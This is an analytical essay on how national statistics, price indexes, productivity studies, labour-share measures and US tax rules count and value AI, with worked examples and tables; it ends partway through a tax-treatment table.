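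Counts of agents are almost as easy to inflate. If the insurer split each role in two, it would have 24 agents but process no more claims. McKinsey's 25,000 agents make up 38% of its combined workforce of 65,000, but that percentage means little unless we know what each agent does.

Statisticians prefer hours to headcounts for people too. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* recommends measuring labor input by total hours actually worked, though many analysts use the number of people employed instead. Hours are harder to define for AI. The SNA counts short rests as hours worked, along with time when a person is available but cannot work because of a temporary interruption. Under that rule, statisticians would probably count the 1,500 hours that the insurer's copies are open rather than the 300 in which they are active.

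Waiting time is a large part of the total. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarizes a study of Anthropic's own staff, which found that by August 2026 the agents they directed were working six hours for every human hour. Agents were idle for 80% of an interactive session, waiting for a person to answer. If all six hours came from such sessions and included the waiting, the agents would have been active for only 1.2 hours per human hour. Even active hours are a poor measure of output, because an upgrade that made the insurer's AI twice as fast would cut them from 300 to 150 with no change in the work done.

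Applying the SNA's rule for people with several jobs to AI would give an even stranger result. Each person counts once, in the job that takes the most hours. If 10,000 firms used one model and statisticians treated the model as the worker, it would add one person to employment, in the industry of whichever firm used it most.

Statisticians weight hours by pay to allow for differences in skill. Applying this method to the insurer's AI would give it little weight. The AI costs $8 per active hour, so its 300 hours would count as 80 hours of work by an employee paid $30 an hour, or ten workers at eight hours each. Like growth accounting, the method uses an input's cost as a guide to how much the last unit adds to output. The low weight may therefore correctly reflect the value of one more hour of AI, even though the insurer would need 250 people to replace the whole system.

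Human-equivalents come closest to measuring how much human work the AI does, which is what most people want to know. They do not change when the insurer renames its agents or buys a faster model. But they depend on the person chosen for comparison. If an employee with good ordinary software could process a claim in ten minutes, the estimate falls from 250 workers to 125. Errors also lower the estimate. If staff spend a minute checking each claim and have to redo a tenth of them, the AI saves 1,700 hours instead of 2,000, which is about 213 workers.

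The AI may also do things that nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose it also summarizes each claim, a task that would take an employee another 20 minutes. The estimated number of human-equivalents would double to 500, though the insurer might value the summaries at almost nothing. Such estimates are therefore most useful for work that people did shortly before the AI took over, and least useful for new kinds of work.

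### Unemployment and output per hour

Adding AI workers to employment would make the unemployment rate nearly useless. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. In a country with 95 million people employed and 5 million unemployed, it is 5%. Suppose AI then puts another 5 million people out of work. The rate for people rises to 10%, but if statisticians also count 100 million AI workers as employed, the labor force becomes 200 million and the official rate is still 5%.

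Statisticians would also have to decide how to classify idle copies of AI systems. An idle copy is available for work but not looking for it, so it is not unemployed under the usual definition. If statisticians counted 100 million idle copies as unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise to 37%, and companies could change it further by switching copies on or off.

Output per hour would depend almost entirely on the choice of unit. Before the insurer adopted AI, its 300 employees worked 2,400 hours and produced $96,000 in value added a day. The AI replaced the 250 who handled claims, leaving 50 employees, and sales did not change.

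| What statisticians count | Hours a day | Value added per hour |
|---|---|---|
| People, before AI | 2,400 | $40 |
| People only, with AI as an intermediate input | 400 | $234 |
| People and active AI hours | 700 | $137 |
| People and open AI hours | 1,900 | $51 |
| People and human-equivalents | 2,400 | $40 |

The second line subtracts the $2,400 AI bill from value added. The other lines with AI treat it as pay, so value added stays at $96,000.

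If the AI's work is counted in human-equivalent hours, productivity does not rise, as in the earlier ten-worker example, because those hours are by definition the hours that people would have needed for the same claims. The $234 figure overstates how productive the remaining 50 employees are on their own, but it reflects how little human time the insurer now needs. If agencies published human-equivalent hours in a separate column beside human hours, economists could study both without combining them.

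## Measuring how much AI a dollar buys

Human-equivalents are one way to measure the quantity of AI, but statisticians measure most inputs by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. If a firm spends $100 on AI in each of two years and the price halves, it gets twice as much AI in the second year, though its recorded spending is the same. Any error in the deflator therefore causes an error in measured productivity.

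Statisticians need a deflator whether they count AI as an intermediate input or as capital. Counting AI as labor, in human-equivalent hours, also implies a price, because dividing spending by those hours gives a price per hour. The insurer in the earlier example paid $2,400 for 2,000 such hours, or $1.20 an hour. If $2,400 bought 4,000 hours a year later, the price would have halved.

The same price index may work for more than one classification. Bontadini and colleagues argue that in a competitive market, the fee for using AI falls at the same rate as the price of the underlying asset if depreciation and the required return stay the same. Statistical agencies could then also use an index of fees to deflate the asset, including the shadow capital stock.

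### Matched models and hedonic regression

A matched-model index compares the price of the same product in two periods and leaves out products on sale in only one of them. This works well for products that change slowly. But suppose a provider sells a model at $10 per million tokens for eight months, then replaces it with a much better one at the same price. Neither model's price changed, so the index stays flat, even though customers now get more for their money.

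Hedonic regression, the method that Corrado suggested for bundled software, can put a value on the improvement. In a simple version for AI:

log of price = constant + (*b* × capability score) + effect of the period

The coefficient *b* measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model. The period effect measures how the price of a model with a given score has changed. If sellers charge 5% more for each additional point, and a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one at the same $10, its quality-adjusted price is about 39% lower.

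The two methods give very different results for AI. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) applies both to token prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The hedonic index, which covers 496 models, falls about 40% a year, while the matched-model indexes fall about 7%. Rising capability accounts for the whole hedonic decline, so buyers were getting better models without paying less per token.

Hedonic regression is also hard to use for products that change this fast. Bontadini and colleagues point out that it needs a stable set of characteristics, but AI often improves through breakthroughs that no existing characteristic describes. When developers began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, there was no earlier price for that ability. Statisticians also have to keep re-estimating *b* from whatever models are on sale. The 95% interval for the hedonic index in *The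 Price of Intelligence* ranges from a fall of about 10% a year to a fall of about 59% a year.

### What US agencies use

For prepackaged software, the BEA starts from the BLS producer price index for software publishing, excluding games, and adjusts it for quality. For cloud computing, it has supplemented BLS producer prices with quality-adjusted prices from the research firm 451 Research since the 2023 revision of its accounts. Neither method measures AI prices separately. Highfill and colleagues expect that the BEA would need private data to estimate AI prices until government agencies collect their own.

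Getting those data may be difficult. Coyle explains in *Measuring AI* that cloud companies do not give statistical agencies their prices, so researchers have had to collect them from websites. Coyle also cites engineering estimates in which the cost of computing falls much faster than any official price index.

For now, the effect on the overall software deflator is probably modest. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services made up 6% of the global software market in 2025. If an official index gave AI that weight and recorded no change in its price while the true price fell 38.5% a year, the index would understate the annual fall in software prices by about 2.3 percentage points. The error would grow with AI's share of the market.

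### An index of leading models

Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. For each model, they average the posted prices of a million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and a million output tokens (the text the model writes). The starting point is OpenAI's GPT-4, at $45. They then adjust for quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score:

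capability-adjusted price = posted price ÷ (the model's score ÷ GPT-4's score)

They fit a trend to 19 of the releases, giving full weight to 13 and a quarter weight to the six that launched at unusually high prices. They exclude DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose very low price they regard as a market-entry strategy, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $94.50 and was aimed at specialists.

Posted prices fall by 24.5% a year and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5%. The 95% intervals are wide, from a 46% fall to a 6% rise for posted prices and from a 56% to a 14% fall for capability-adjusted prices.

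The trend in posted prices also depends heavily on individual models. The estimated fall is about 12% a year without GPT-4, the first release, and about 31% without GPT-5.4 Pro, the last. GPT-5.4 Pro has full weight even though it cost $21 and GPT-5 cost only $6. Some release dates also look wrong, since the appendix lists GPT-5 in January 2026 and o3 in October 2025, but Epoch AI lists them in August and April 2025.

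### Does the adjustment work?

Both trends use the same posted prices, so the gap between them depends only on the capability scores, which can be checked against Epoch AI's published ones. In the appendix, GPT-5.4 Pro's posted price is 46.7% of GPT-4's and its adjusted price is 25.1%, which implies that its score is 1.86 times GPT-4's. But Epoch AI's published scores are 126.2 for GPT-4 and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro, a ratio of only 1.26.

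The appendix also conflicts with the paper's description of the scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5's score is 15% higher, but the index values in the appendix imply about 30%. Bontadini and colleagues filled in missing scores by assuming growth of 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. Those assumptions don't explain the difference either, because three years of growth at those rates would raise GPT-4's score by only about 30%.

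When the same regression uses Epoch AI's published scores, the capability-adjusted price falls by about 30% a year, and the gap is 6 percentage points instead of 14. In a short summary of the work, Haskel (2026), one of the paper's four authors, also gives the quality-adjusted fall as 30%.

A deeper problem is that dividing by the score makes little sense in the first place. The scale comes from a statistical model, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, that places the capabilities of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one line. Differences between scores are informative, but Epoch AI warns that the scale is arbitrary and that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Ratios are then meaningless too, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch AI could add 100 to every score, or subtract 100, without changing anything about the models:

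| Change to every score | GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Implied gain in quality | Adjusted price of GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 100 | 26 | 59 | 124% | $9 |
| None | 126 | 159 | 26% | $17 |
| Add 100 | 226 | 259 | 14% | $18 |

So the 30% figure is calculated correctly, but it has no firm meaning. A hedonic regression like the one above avoids this problem because adding 100 to every score changes only the constant term.

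Another option is to convert scores into something with a natural zero. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon estimated by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. At that rate, the 32-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 Pro would mean a time horizon about 90 times as long. If quality rose in proportion, the adjusted price would be about $0.24. But a customer who needs only short tasks gains little from a longer time horizon, so this method probably overstates the improvement for many buyers.

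An official index would also face practical problems. Epoch AI re-estimates all its scores as new results arrive, so past quality adjustments can change. Developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that statistical agencies would have to agree on methods and governance with the private organizations that produce the scores.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

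Economists can track what it costs to match an old model's performance instead of scoring each new model. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using prices up to early 2025. The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. For GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year, or 97.5%. GPT-4 scored 33% on those questions in March 2023. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at less than a three-hundredth of GPT-4's price per token. The fastest declines were recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

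These falls are much larger than those in the index of leading models because they apply to a different kind of buyer. A retailer that sorts customer emails can switch to the cheapest model that does the job, while a law firm that moves to each new leading model gets better work instead of most of that saving. Prices also fall faster for cheaper models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which are annual falls of about 47% and 36%.

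A national index would have to combine such buyers, and the weights can matter as much as the prices. Coyle describes a similar problem in British telecommunications, where companies charge more per byte for text messages than for other data. An index weighted by data volume falls sharply as cheap data use grows, while one weighted by revenue falls modestly. Coyle thinks neither is right, since customers care about what the bytes contain.

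Tokens raise the same difficulty. Suppose businesses buy 10 million tokens from a large model at $10 per million and 10 million from a small one at $1 per million. The next year they buy 90 million from the small model, and nothing else changes. The average price per million tokens falls from $5.50 to $1.90, or by 65%, although neither model's price has changed. If the additional tokens replace work that the large model could have done, buyers have gained something like a price cut. If the additional tokens go to new and trivial uses, the fall in the average greatly exaggerates the gain.

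### The price of a finished task

Customers pay for tokens but want results, and the number of tokens per result changes too. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens to review a contract. A new reasoning model costs $6 per million but uses 60,000 tokens for the same task.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $6 | −40% |
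| Cost of one attempt | $0.20 | $0.36 | +80% |
| Share of reviews that are correct | 50% | 90% | |
| Cost per correct review | $0.40 | $0.40 | none |

An index of token prices would fall 40%, although a correct review costs as much as before. Even the last line is incomplete, because it leaves out the cost of having a lawyer find and fix the mistakes. If each failure costs $5 of a lawyer's time, the new model is far cheaper overall.

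In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compare the dollar cost of running whole benchmarks. They find that much of AI's progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, but that the price of a given level of performance still fell very fast. They also cite estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2 on another, a difference that a single deflator for AI would hide.

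Some sellers now charge by result, which should make measurement easier. Salesforce sells its Agentforce agents at a fixed rate per completed conversation. Bontadini and colleagues suggest adjusting such prices for the share of tasks that an agent completes without human help, but leave the work to future research. Comparing the prices of office software packages with and without AI features would still miss any improvement in the features themselves.

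### From the price index to productivity

Suppose a group of businesses increases its spending on AI by 50% in a year, and AI makes up 2% of its costs. Its output grows by 5%, of which inputs other than AI contribute 2 percentage points. Growth accountants usually measure growth in logarithms, which suit large changes better than ordinary percentages:

growth of AI quantity = log change in spending − log change in price

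The log change in spending is 0.41. A 24.5% fall in price is a log change of −0.28, so the log quantity of AI grows by 0.69. Multiplying this by the 2% cost share gives a contribution of 1.4 percentage points.

| Price index | Annual price change | Quantity of AI, previous year = 1 | AI's contribution to output growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted token price | −24.5% | 2.0 | 1.4 points | 1.6% |
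| Capability-adjusted, with published scores | −30% | 2.1 | 1.5 points | 1.5% |
| Capability-adjusted, as reported | −38.5% | 2.4 | 1.8 points | 1.2% |

Moving from the slowest to the fastest price decline in the table shifts 0.4 points of growth from TFP to AI, even though the businesses produced and spent the same amounts in every row. Using the published scores changes the posted-price result by only a little over 0.1 points.

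Epoch AI's 40-fold annual price fall would imply that AI contributed 8.2 points and that TFP shrank by about 5%, which seems implausible. The better explanation is that businesses spend most of their AI budget on newer models, so an index for 2023-level performance is the wrong deflator for their spending.

A deflator that misses part of the decline in AI prices overstates productivity growth in industries that use AI but understates it in the industry that sells AI, because AI is that industry's output instead of its input. Suppose the selling industry's revenue also grows by 50% and its inputs grow by 0.40 in logs. Deflating its revenue by the posted token price gives output growth of 0.69 and TFP growth of 0.29. Using the reported capability-adjusted price gives 0.89 and 0.49.

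Bontadini and colleagues use a related result from the economist Nicholas Oulton. In the long run, the price of AI relative to the price of what its users sell should fall at about the rate by which total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the AI industry exceeds TFP growth among its users. This makes falling AI prices a possible sign of takeoff. But a price war can also lower prices temporarily by cutting profit margins, without raising productivity.

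Whether the errors cancel in the national figures depends on who buys and sells the AI. If domestic providers sell only to domestic businesses, as an intermediate input, the two errors are equal in dollars and offset each other. If domestic providers sell to households or foreign customers, the providers' output is understated and no domestic business has an offsetting error, so real GDP growth is understated. If domestic businesses import their AI, only the users' error remains, and real GDP and TFP growth are overstated.

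When businesses buy AI as an asset, the errors follow the same pattern as the productivity J-curve. Recorded growth in real investment, and therefore in GDP, is too low at first. Later, the uncounted capital services push measured TFP growth back up.

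## What the official figures have shown since 2023

Most estimates of AI's contribution to US growth start from investment in computing equipment and software, because the national accounts don't report AI separately. That investment has been very large, but much of the equipment is imported, and subtracting imports can completely change an estimate.

### Investment before and after imports

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) calculates how much technology investment contributed to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. An item's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Investment in information processing equipment and software is about 4% of GDP. It grew at an annual rate of 36% in the first quarter, so it contributed more than 1 percentage point to growth.

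Imports of computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 236% in the same quarter. After subtracting these imports, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a contribution to growth of about 0.3 percentage points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that this was around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters.

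The newest figures show the same pattern. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate for that quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But imports of computers and semiconductors roughly canceled out investment in computers and software, according to economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) on Econbrowser.

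Imported AI equipment did not hold back US growth in that quarter, because matching investment offsets the imports subtracted in calculating GDP, as with the imported chip described earlier. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 points off growth, but that figure counts only the subtraction. The imports show that other countries produced much of what American companies were installing.

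### Why the estimates range so widely

Carpinelli and colleagues also quote estimates that do not subtract imports. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, and the research firm Evercore ISI put the contribution of AI investment at 70%.

| Estimate | Period | Imports | AI or technology's part in growth |
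|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, equipment and software | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | 92% |
| Evercore ISI, AI investment | First half of 2025 | Not subtracted | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, value added of technology industries | First half of 2025 | Never included | About 40% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, equipment and software | First half of 2025 | Subtracted | About 28% |
| Econbrowser, computers and software | Third quarter of 2026 | Subtracted | About zero |

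The 28% is calculated from their quarterly figures. The value-added estimate is higher because it covers what technology industries produce and sell, including services from existing data centers. It also includes a lot of ordinary computer work.

Contributions in percentage points are a safer guide than shares of growth, which are unstable when growth is low. A contribution of 0.2 points would have been all of the growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, when GDP grew at a rate of 0.2%, but only 5% of growth in the third quarter of 2026. Revisions to GDP also change these shares. Carpinelli and colleagues worked with figures in which GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6% in early 2025, while the current figure, charted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), is growth of 0.1%.

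Economists also disagree about which spending to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), adds data center buildings and power facilities, though some of those power facilities serve factories and homes. The note also mentions a method that extends the pre-2023 trend and counts only investment above it as AI. This method excludes ordinary office computers, but it becomes less reliable the further the trend is extended.

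Imports raise a similar problem, because the trade figures do not separate servers for data centers from laptops for households. Chinn subtracts all computer imports, which overstates how much they offset AI investment. Soto and colleagues multiply computer imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, they would subtract 60% of computer imports from AI investment. The net contribution they estimate is positive from 2025 through early 2026 but varies a great deal by quarter.

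Timing can also distort the result. Kommersant links the surge in imports to a tariff due in December 2026. If a company imports servers worth 100 in September and installs them in November, inventories rise by 100 in the third quarter and GDP is unaffected. But an analyst who subtracts AI imports from AI investment gets −100 for the third quarter and +100 for the fourth.

In *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points*, EconoTimes (2026) reports an estimate of AI's contribution to US growth by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. His 1.3 points are compatible with Chinn's zero if they refer to investment alone. The net figures are the right measure of how much AI construction has raised US production, but they are probably somewhat too low, because official exports omit the value that Nvidia adds to chips made abroad. Gross domestic income, the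 total of incomes from production, does include that value, but in real terms it grew at 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, hardly faster than GDP.

These estimates all measure the building of AI capacity, so they depend little on how statisticians classify customers' payments for AI. They depend much more on treating servers as fixed assets. If an imported server were recorded as an intermediate input instead, there would be no matching investment to offset the import.

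### Industries that use more AI

Highfill and Samuels look for AI's effect on productivity by comparing the change in AI-intensive industries after 2021 with the change in all others. This method, called difference in differences, removes anything that affected every industry equally, such as a recession. They class an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for the share of companies using AI in 2022. The five sectors that qualified were information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and education.

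They estimate that AI-intensive industries had TFP growth about 2.1 points a year higher than it would otherwise have been, and labor productivity growth 1.3 points higher. The averages in the paper show where the two estimates come from:

| Average growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |
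| Labor productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| Labor productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |

Labor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew at almost the same rate as before. Nearly all of the 1.3-point difference comes from a slowdown in the other industries, which include mining, construction and hotels. Crediting AI with the difference requires assuming that software publishers and law firms would have slowed just as much without it, which is a strong assumption for the two years after the pandemic. About two-fifths of the TFP estimate depends on the same assumption.

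Also, only 5.2% of companies reported using AI in 2022, including those that had only tested it, and a sector qualified as AI-intensive if just over 7% of its companies used it. Unless these companies were unusually large, they are unlikely to have raised the TFP growth of whole industries by 2 percentage points.

When Highfill and Samuels instead choose the AI-intensive sectors by AI use in 2018, finance replaces education and the other four stay the same. The TFP estimate falls to 0.9 points and the labor productivity estimate to 0.55, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on TFP runs from roughly −1 to +3 points, so these results are not evidence that AI had no effect.

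The 2022 measure is closer to the AI people now have in mind, but it overlaps with the period under study, so industries may have tried AI because they were already doing well and could afford it. The 2018 measure avoids this overlap but identifies users of older systems, such as sales forecasting. A result that depends on swapping one sector out of five is weak evidence, and Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary.

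The finding that labor contributed less to output growth in AI-intensive industries does hold with either year. In the main version, the hours of workers under 25 also rose relative to those of workers aged 25 to 44, while their relative hourly pay fell. The rise in hours seems at odds with the research that Soto and colleagues cite, in which firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people.

The choice of year matters more here than how AI is classified, because the BEA's industry data follow the KLEMS framework, in which moving a well-measured input from one class to another does not change total factor productivity.

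### Costs and prices

A companion paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), applies the same method to costs and prices. The prices that AI-intensive industries charge grew about 2% a year more slowly than they otherwise would have, and this result still holds after the switch to 2018.

Slower output price growth in AI-intensive industries is mostly not independent evidence that their productivity grew faster. In these accounts, an industry's output price growth equals the growth of its input prices, weighted by their shares of cost, minus its total factor productivity (TFP) growth, so higher measured TFP growth means lower price growth unless input prices rise faster. Only the input prices add new information, which is that labor and materials also contributed less to output price growth in AI-intensive industries.

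Highfill and Samuels also find that costs in these industries shifted from labor toward capital and materials in 2022 and 2023. They mention no similar increase for purchased services, which would include most AI subscriptions. This is unsurprising given how few companies used AI, and it suggests that rented AI had not yet replaced much labor. They ask for data on each industry's AI spending, which would let economists test this directly.

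BLS cites research finding that industries more exposed to AI have faster labor productivity growth and are becoming more capital-intensive. But Soto and colleagues find that the gap between more and less exposed industries has been fairly steady over time, so much of it may predate modern AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022, and that AI adoption explains little of the change in each industry's contribution.

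In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an adjustment for AI productivity gains to its baseline for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS warns that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary.

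### Software and half of productivity growth

Corrado cited a much larger estimate by Bontadini and colleagues. They estimate that software contributed about 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0 percent annual growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.4 points a year from 2012 to 2017.

They add two effects. The production effect is the TFP growth of the industries that make software, multiplied by their share of the economy. Those industries produce about 6% of value added and their TFP grew by 5.6% a year, so this effect contributes nearly 0.4 points. The use effect is the growth of software capital per hour of work, multiplied by software's share of income. That share was about 7% and software capital per hour grew by nearly 10% a year, so this effect contributes almost 0.7 points. "Software" here includes software R&D, which they estimate made up 45% of US business R&D in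 2022.

This result depends on classification more than any other in the productivity debate, because the use effect exists only if the accounts treat software as capital. If they treated firms' software purchases as intermediate inputs, as they did before 1999, there would be no software capital stock to grow. AI that firms rent enters the capital stock only through the provider, for example through its spending on R&D.

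The larger difficulty is working out how much of this software is AI. Its contribution to productivity growth began to rise in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The same economists estimate that AI makes up 6% of the global software market in 2025. If AI made up the same share of software's contribution, it would account for about 0.06 points of annual productivity growth. That is probably too low, since AI makes up a larger share of software research than of software sales, and older products contain AI too. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between 0.06 and 1.0 points, and Bontadini and colleagues say that more research is needed to link the acceleration to AI conclusively.

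### Why revenue is not value added

AI providers' revenue has grown much faster than anything in the official figures. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At an annual rate, the increase is about $62 billion, or 0.2% of a GDP of more than $30 trillion. If all of it had been domestic value added sold to final buyers, it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth over the year.

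The actual contribution is smaller, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Suppose a provider with revenue of 17 spends 12.6 on computing and other purchases, and 5 on staff and depreciation. Its operating loss is 0.6 and its value added is 4.4. If 6 of its costs went into training a model that it will use for years, statisticians should add 6 to its output, raising its value added to 10.4. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which doesn't affect value added because it has nothing to do with production.

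Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can count the same money more than once. An application company might collect $100 from its customers and pay $60 to a model developer, which pays $40 to a cloud company. Their combined revenue is $200, but if the cloud company buys nothing from other companies, their combined value added is $100. The $72 billion that Bontadini and colleagues estimate for global AI software and services in 2025 includes payments at each stage of such chains. About $19 billion is for applications, $20 billion for access to models, $6 billion for tools and $27 billion for cloud computing.

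Whether the revenue then raises GDP depends on who pays it. Sales to households and foreign customers add to GDP directly. Computing that a developer buys to train a model can also add to GDP directly, but a carmaker's spending on AI raises GDP only if the carmaker produces more.

Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most AI services currently go to final users, because few ordinary businesses have adopted AI. They calculate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. They reason that if new data centers earn back their cost in about a year, AI services could soon add as much to GDP as the investment has.

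No data exist on the split between final and intermediate use, and the assumption looks doubtful. Bontadini and colleagues consider sales of model access to be almost entirely intermediate. The businesses that rent racks of chips are often AI developers, which resell the computing as part of their own services. High rents show that data centers are profitable but don't reliably indicate how much GDP will rise.

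Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted "AI GDP" shows the fastest growth, at more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025. They estimate that spending on computing for training rose only about 2.5-fold each year, so most of the growth evidently comes from the adjustment for falling prices.

### The labor share

The companion BEA paper gives labor's and capital's shares of gross output, which includes the value of intermediate inputs. Dividing labor's share by the sum of the two gives an approximate labor share of value added:

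| | AI-intensive, 1997–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, 1997–2021 | Others, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, share of output | 35.8% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| Capital, share of output | 27.1% | 28.5% | 16.8% | 19.5% |
| Labor, share of value added | 56.9% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Labor's share of value added fell by about 2 points in the AI-intensive industries and by about 4 points in the others. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the larger fall in the AI-intensive industries. Highfill and Samuels find that labor's share of output fell faster in AI-intensive industries during 2022 and 2023, but they measure year-to-year changes. The table compares those two years with a 25-year average, so it also reflects declines from long before 2022. Both comparisons weight small and large industries equally and end before most of the spending on AI.

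Corporate profits rose by $384.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206.0 billion in the third, according to the BEA release. These figures cover all corporations, and without the matching figures for pay they do not show whether the labor share fell.

Even a clear fall in the national labor share could have causes other than AI replacing people. One is how statistical agencies treat model building. In the earlier example of the firm that replaced six employees, the national labor share was 40% with the models recorded as assets and would have been 48% otherwise. A country that records models as assets and invests more in them will show a lower labor share even if nobody's pay changes.

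Depreciation has a similar effect. Suppose GDP is 100, of which 60 is pay and 15 is depreciation. If companies then install short-lived servers that add 3 to both output and depreciation, the labor share of GDP falls from 60% to 58%. Labor's share of net domestic product stays at 71%, because the additional 3 only covers the servers' loss of value. Because so much investment is going into chips that quickly become obsolete, the net share is the better measure to watch.

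A steady labor share would not prove that AI has had little effect. As AI gets cheaper, the change in the share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with AI when their relative cost changes. Suppose the cost of AI falls by 30% and wages stay the same. If the elasticity is 1.5, income from AI rises by about 20% relative to labor income. If it is 0.5, income from AI falls by about 16% relative to labor income, even though firms use more AI than before. Haskel reports that earlier information technology was not very substitutable for labor as a whole. If AI is similar, it could spread through the economy while the labor share holds steady or even rises.

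## How tax codes classify AI, and what that changes

The labor share matters to governments as well as to workers, because about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). A business that replaces staff with AI moves income from that tax base to one that the law taxes more lightly. How much tax it saves depends on categories that resemble those of the national accounts but follow different rules. US federal tax law has no general category for AI, but it has rules for wages, purchased services, equipment and research, and any of them can apply to the same piece of work.

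### One job, five tax treatments

Suppose a profitable US corporation has $100,000 to spend on processing insurance claims. The federal corporate income tax rate is 21%, so each $100 the company deducts saves it $21. This example leaves out state taxes and tax credits.

If the company hires an employee, it can deduct the whole cost. But Social Security and Medicare taxes take 15.3% of the salary, split evenly between employer and employee. If an employee costs the company $100,000 and receives no benefits, the salary is about $92,900 and the payroll tax is about $14,200. The employee also owes about $11,600 in income tax at 2026 rates, if single with no other income.

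If the company buys an AI subscription, it deducts the fee as an ordinary business expense. The fee carries no payroll tax.

If a company buys a server to run AI, the server is an asset with a normal tax life of five years. Section 168(k) of the tax code overrides this with "bonus depreciation", a larger deduction in the first year. The Internal Revenue Service, or IRS (2026), explains that the 2025 tax act set this deduction permanently at 100% for property that companies acquire after January 19, 2025. Under the earlier law, it had been shrinking by 20 percentage points a year and stood at 40% for most property in 2025. Section 168(k) also covers purchased software, according to the text in the Bradford Tax Institute's *IRC Section 168k10A*. Without the bonus, a company would deduct the cost of that software evenly over 36 months, according to Bloomberg Tax's *I.R.C. § 167(a) General Rule*.

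If a company writes its own AI software, the law treats the spending as research. Section 174A, summarized in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025), lets companies deduct domestic research and software development immediately. They have to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, starting at the midpoint of the first year, so they can deduct only a thirtieth of it that year.

| What the company pays for | First-year deduction | Income tax saved in first year | US payroll tax |
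|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | $100,000 | $21,000 | $14,200 |
| An AI subscription | $100,000 | $21,000 | none |
| A server that runs AI | $100,000 | $21,000 | none |
| Software that its US staff write | $100,000 | $21,000 | $14,200 |
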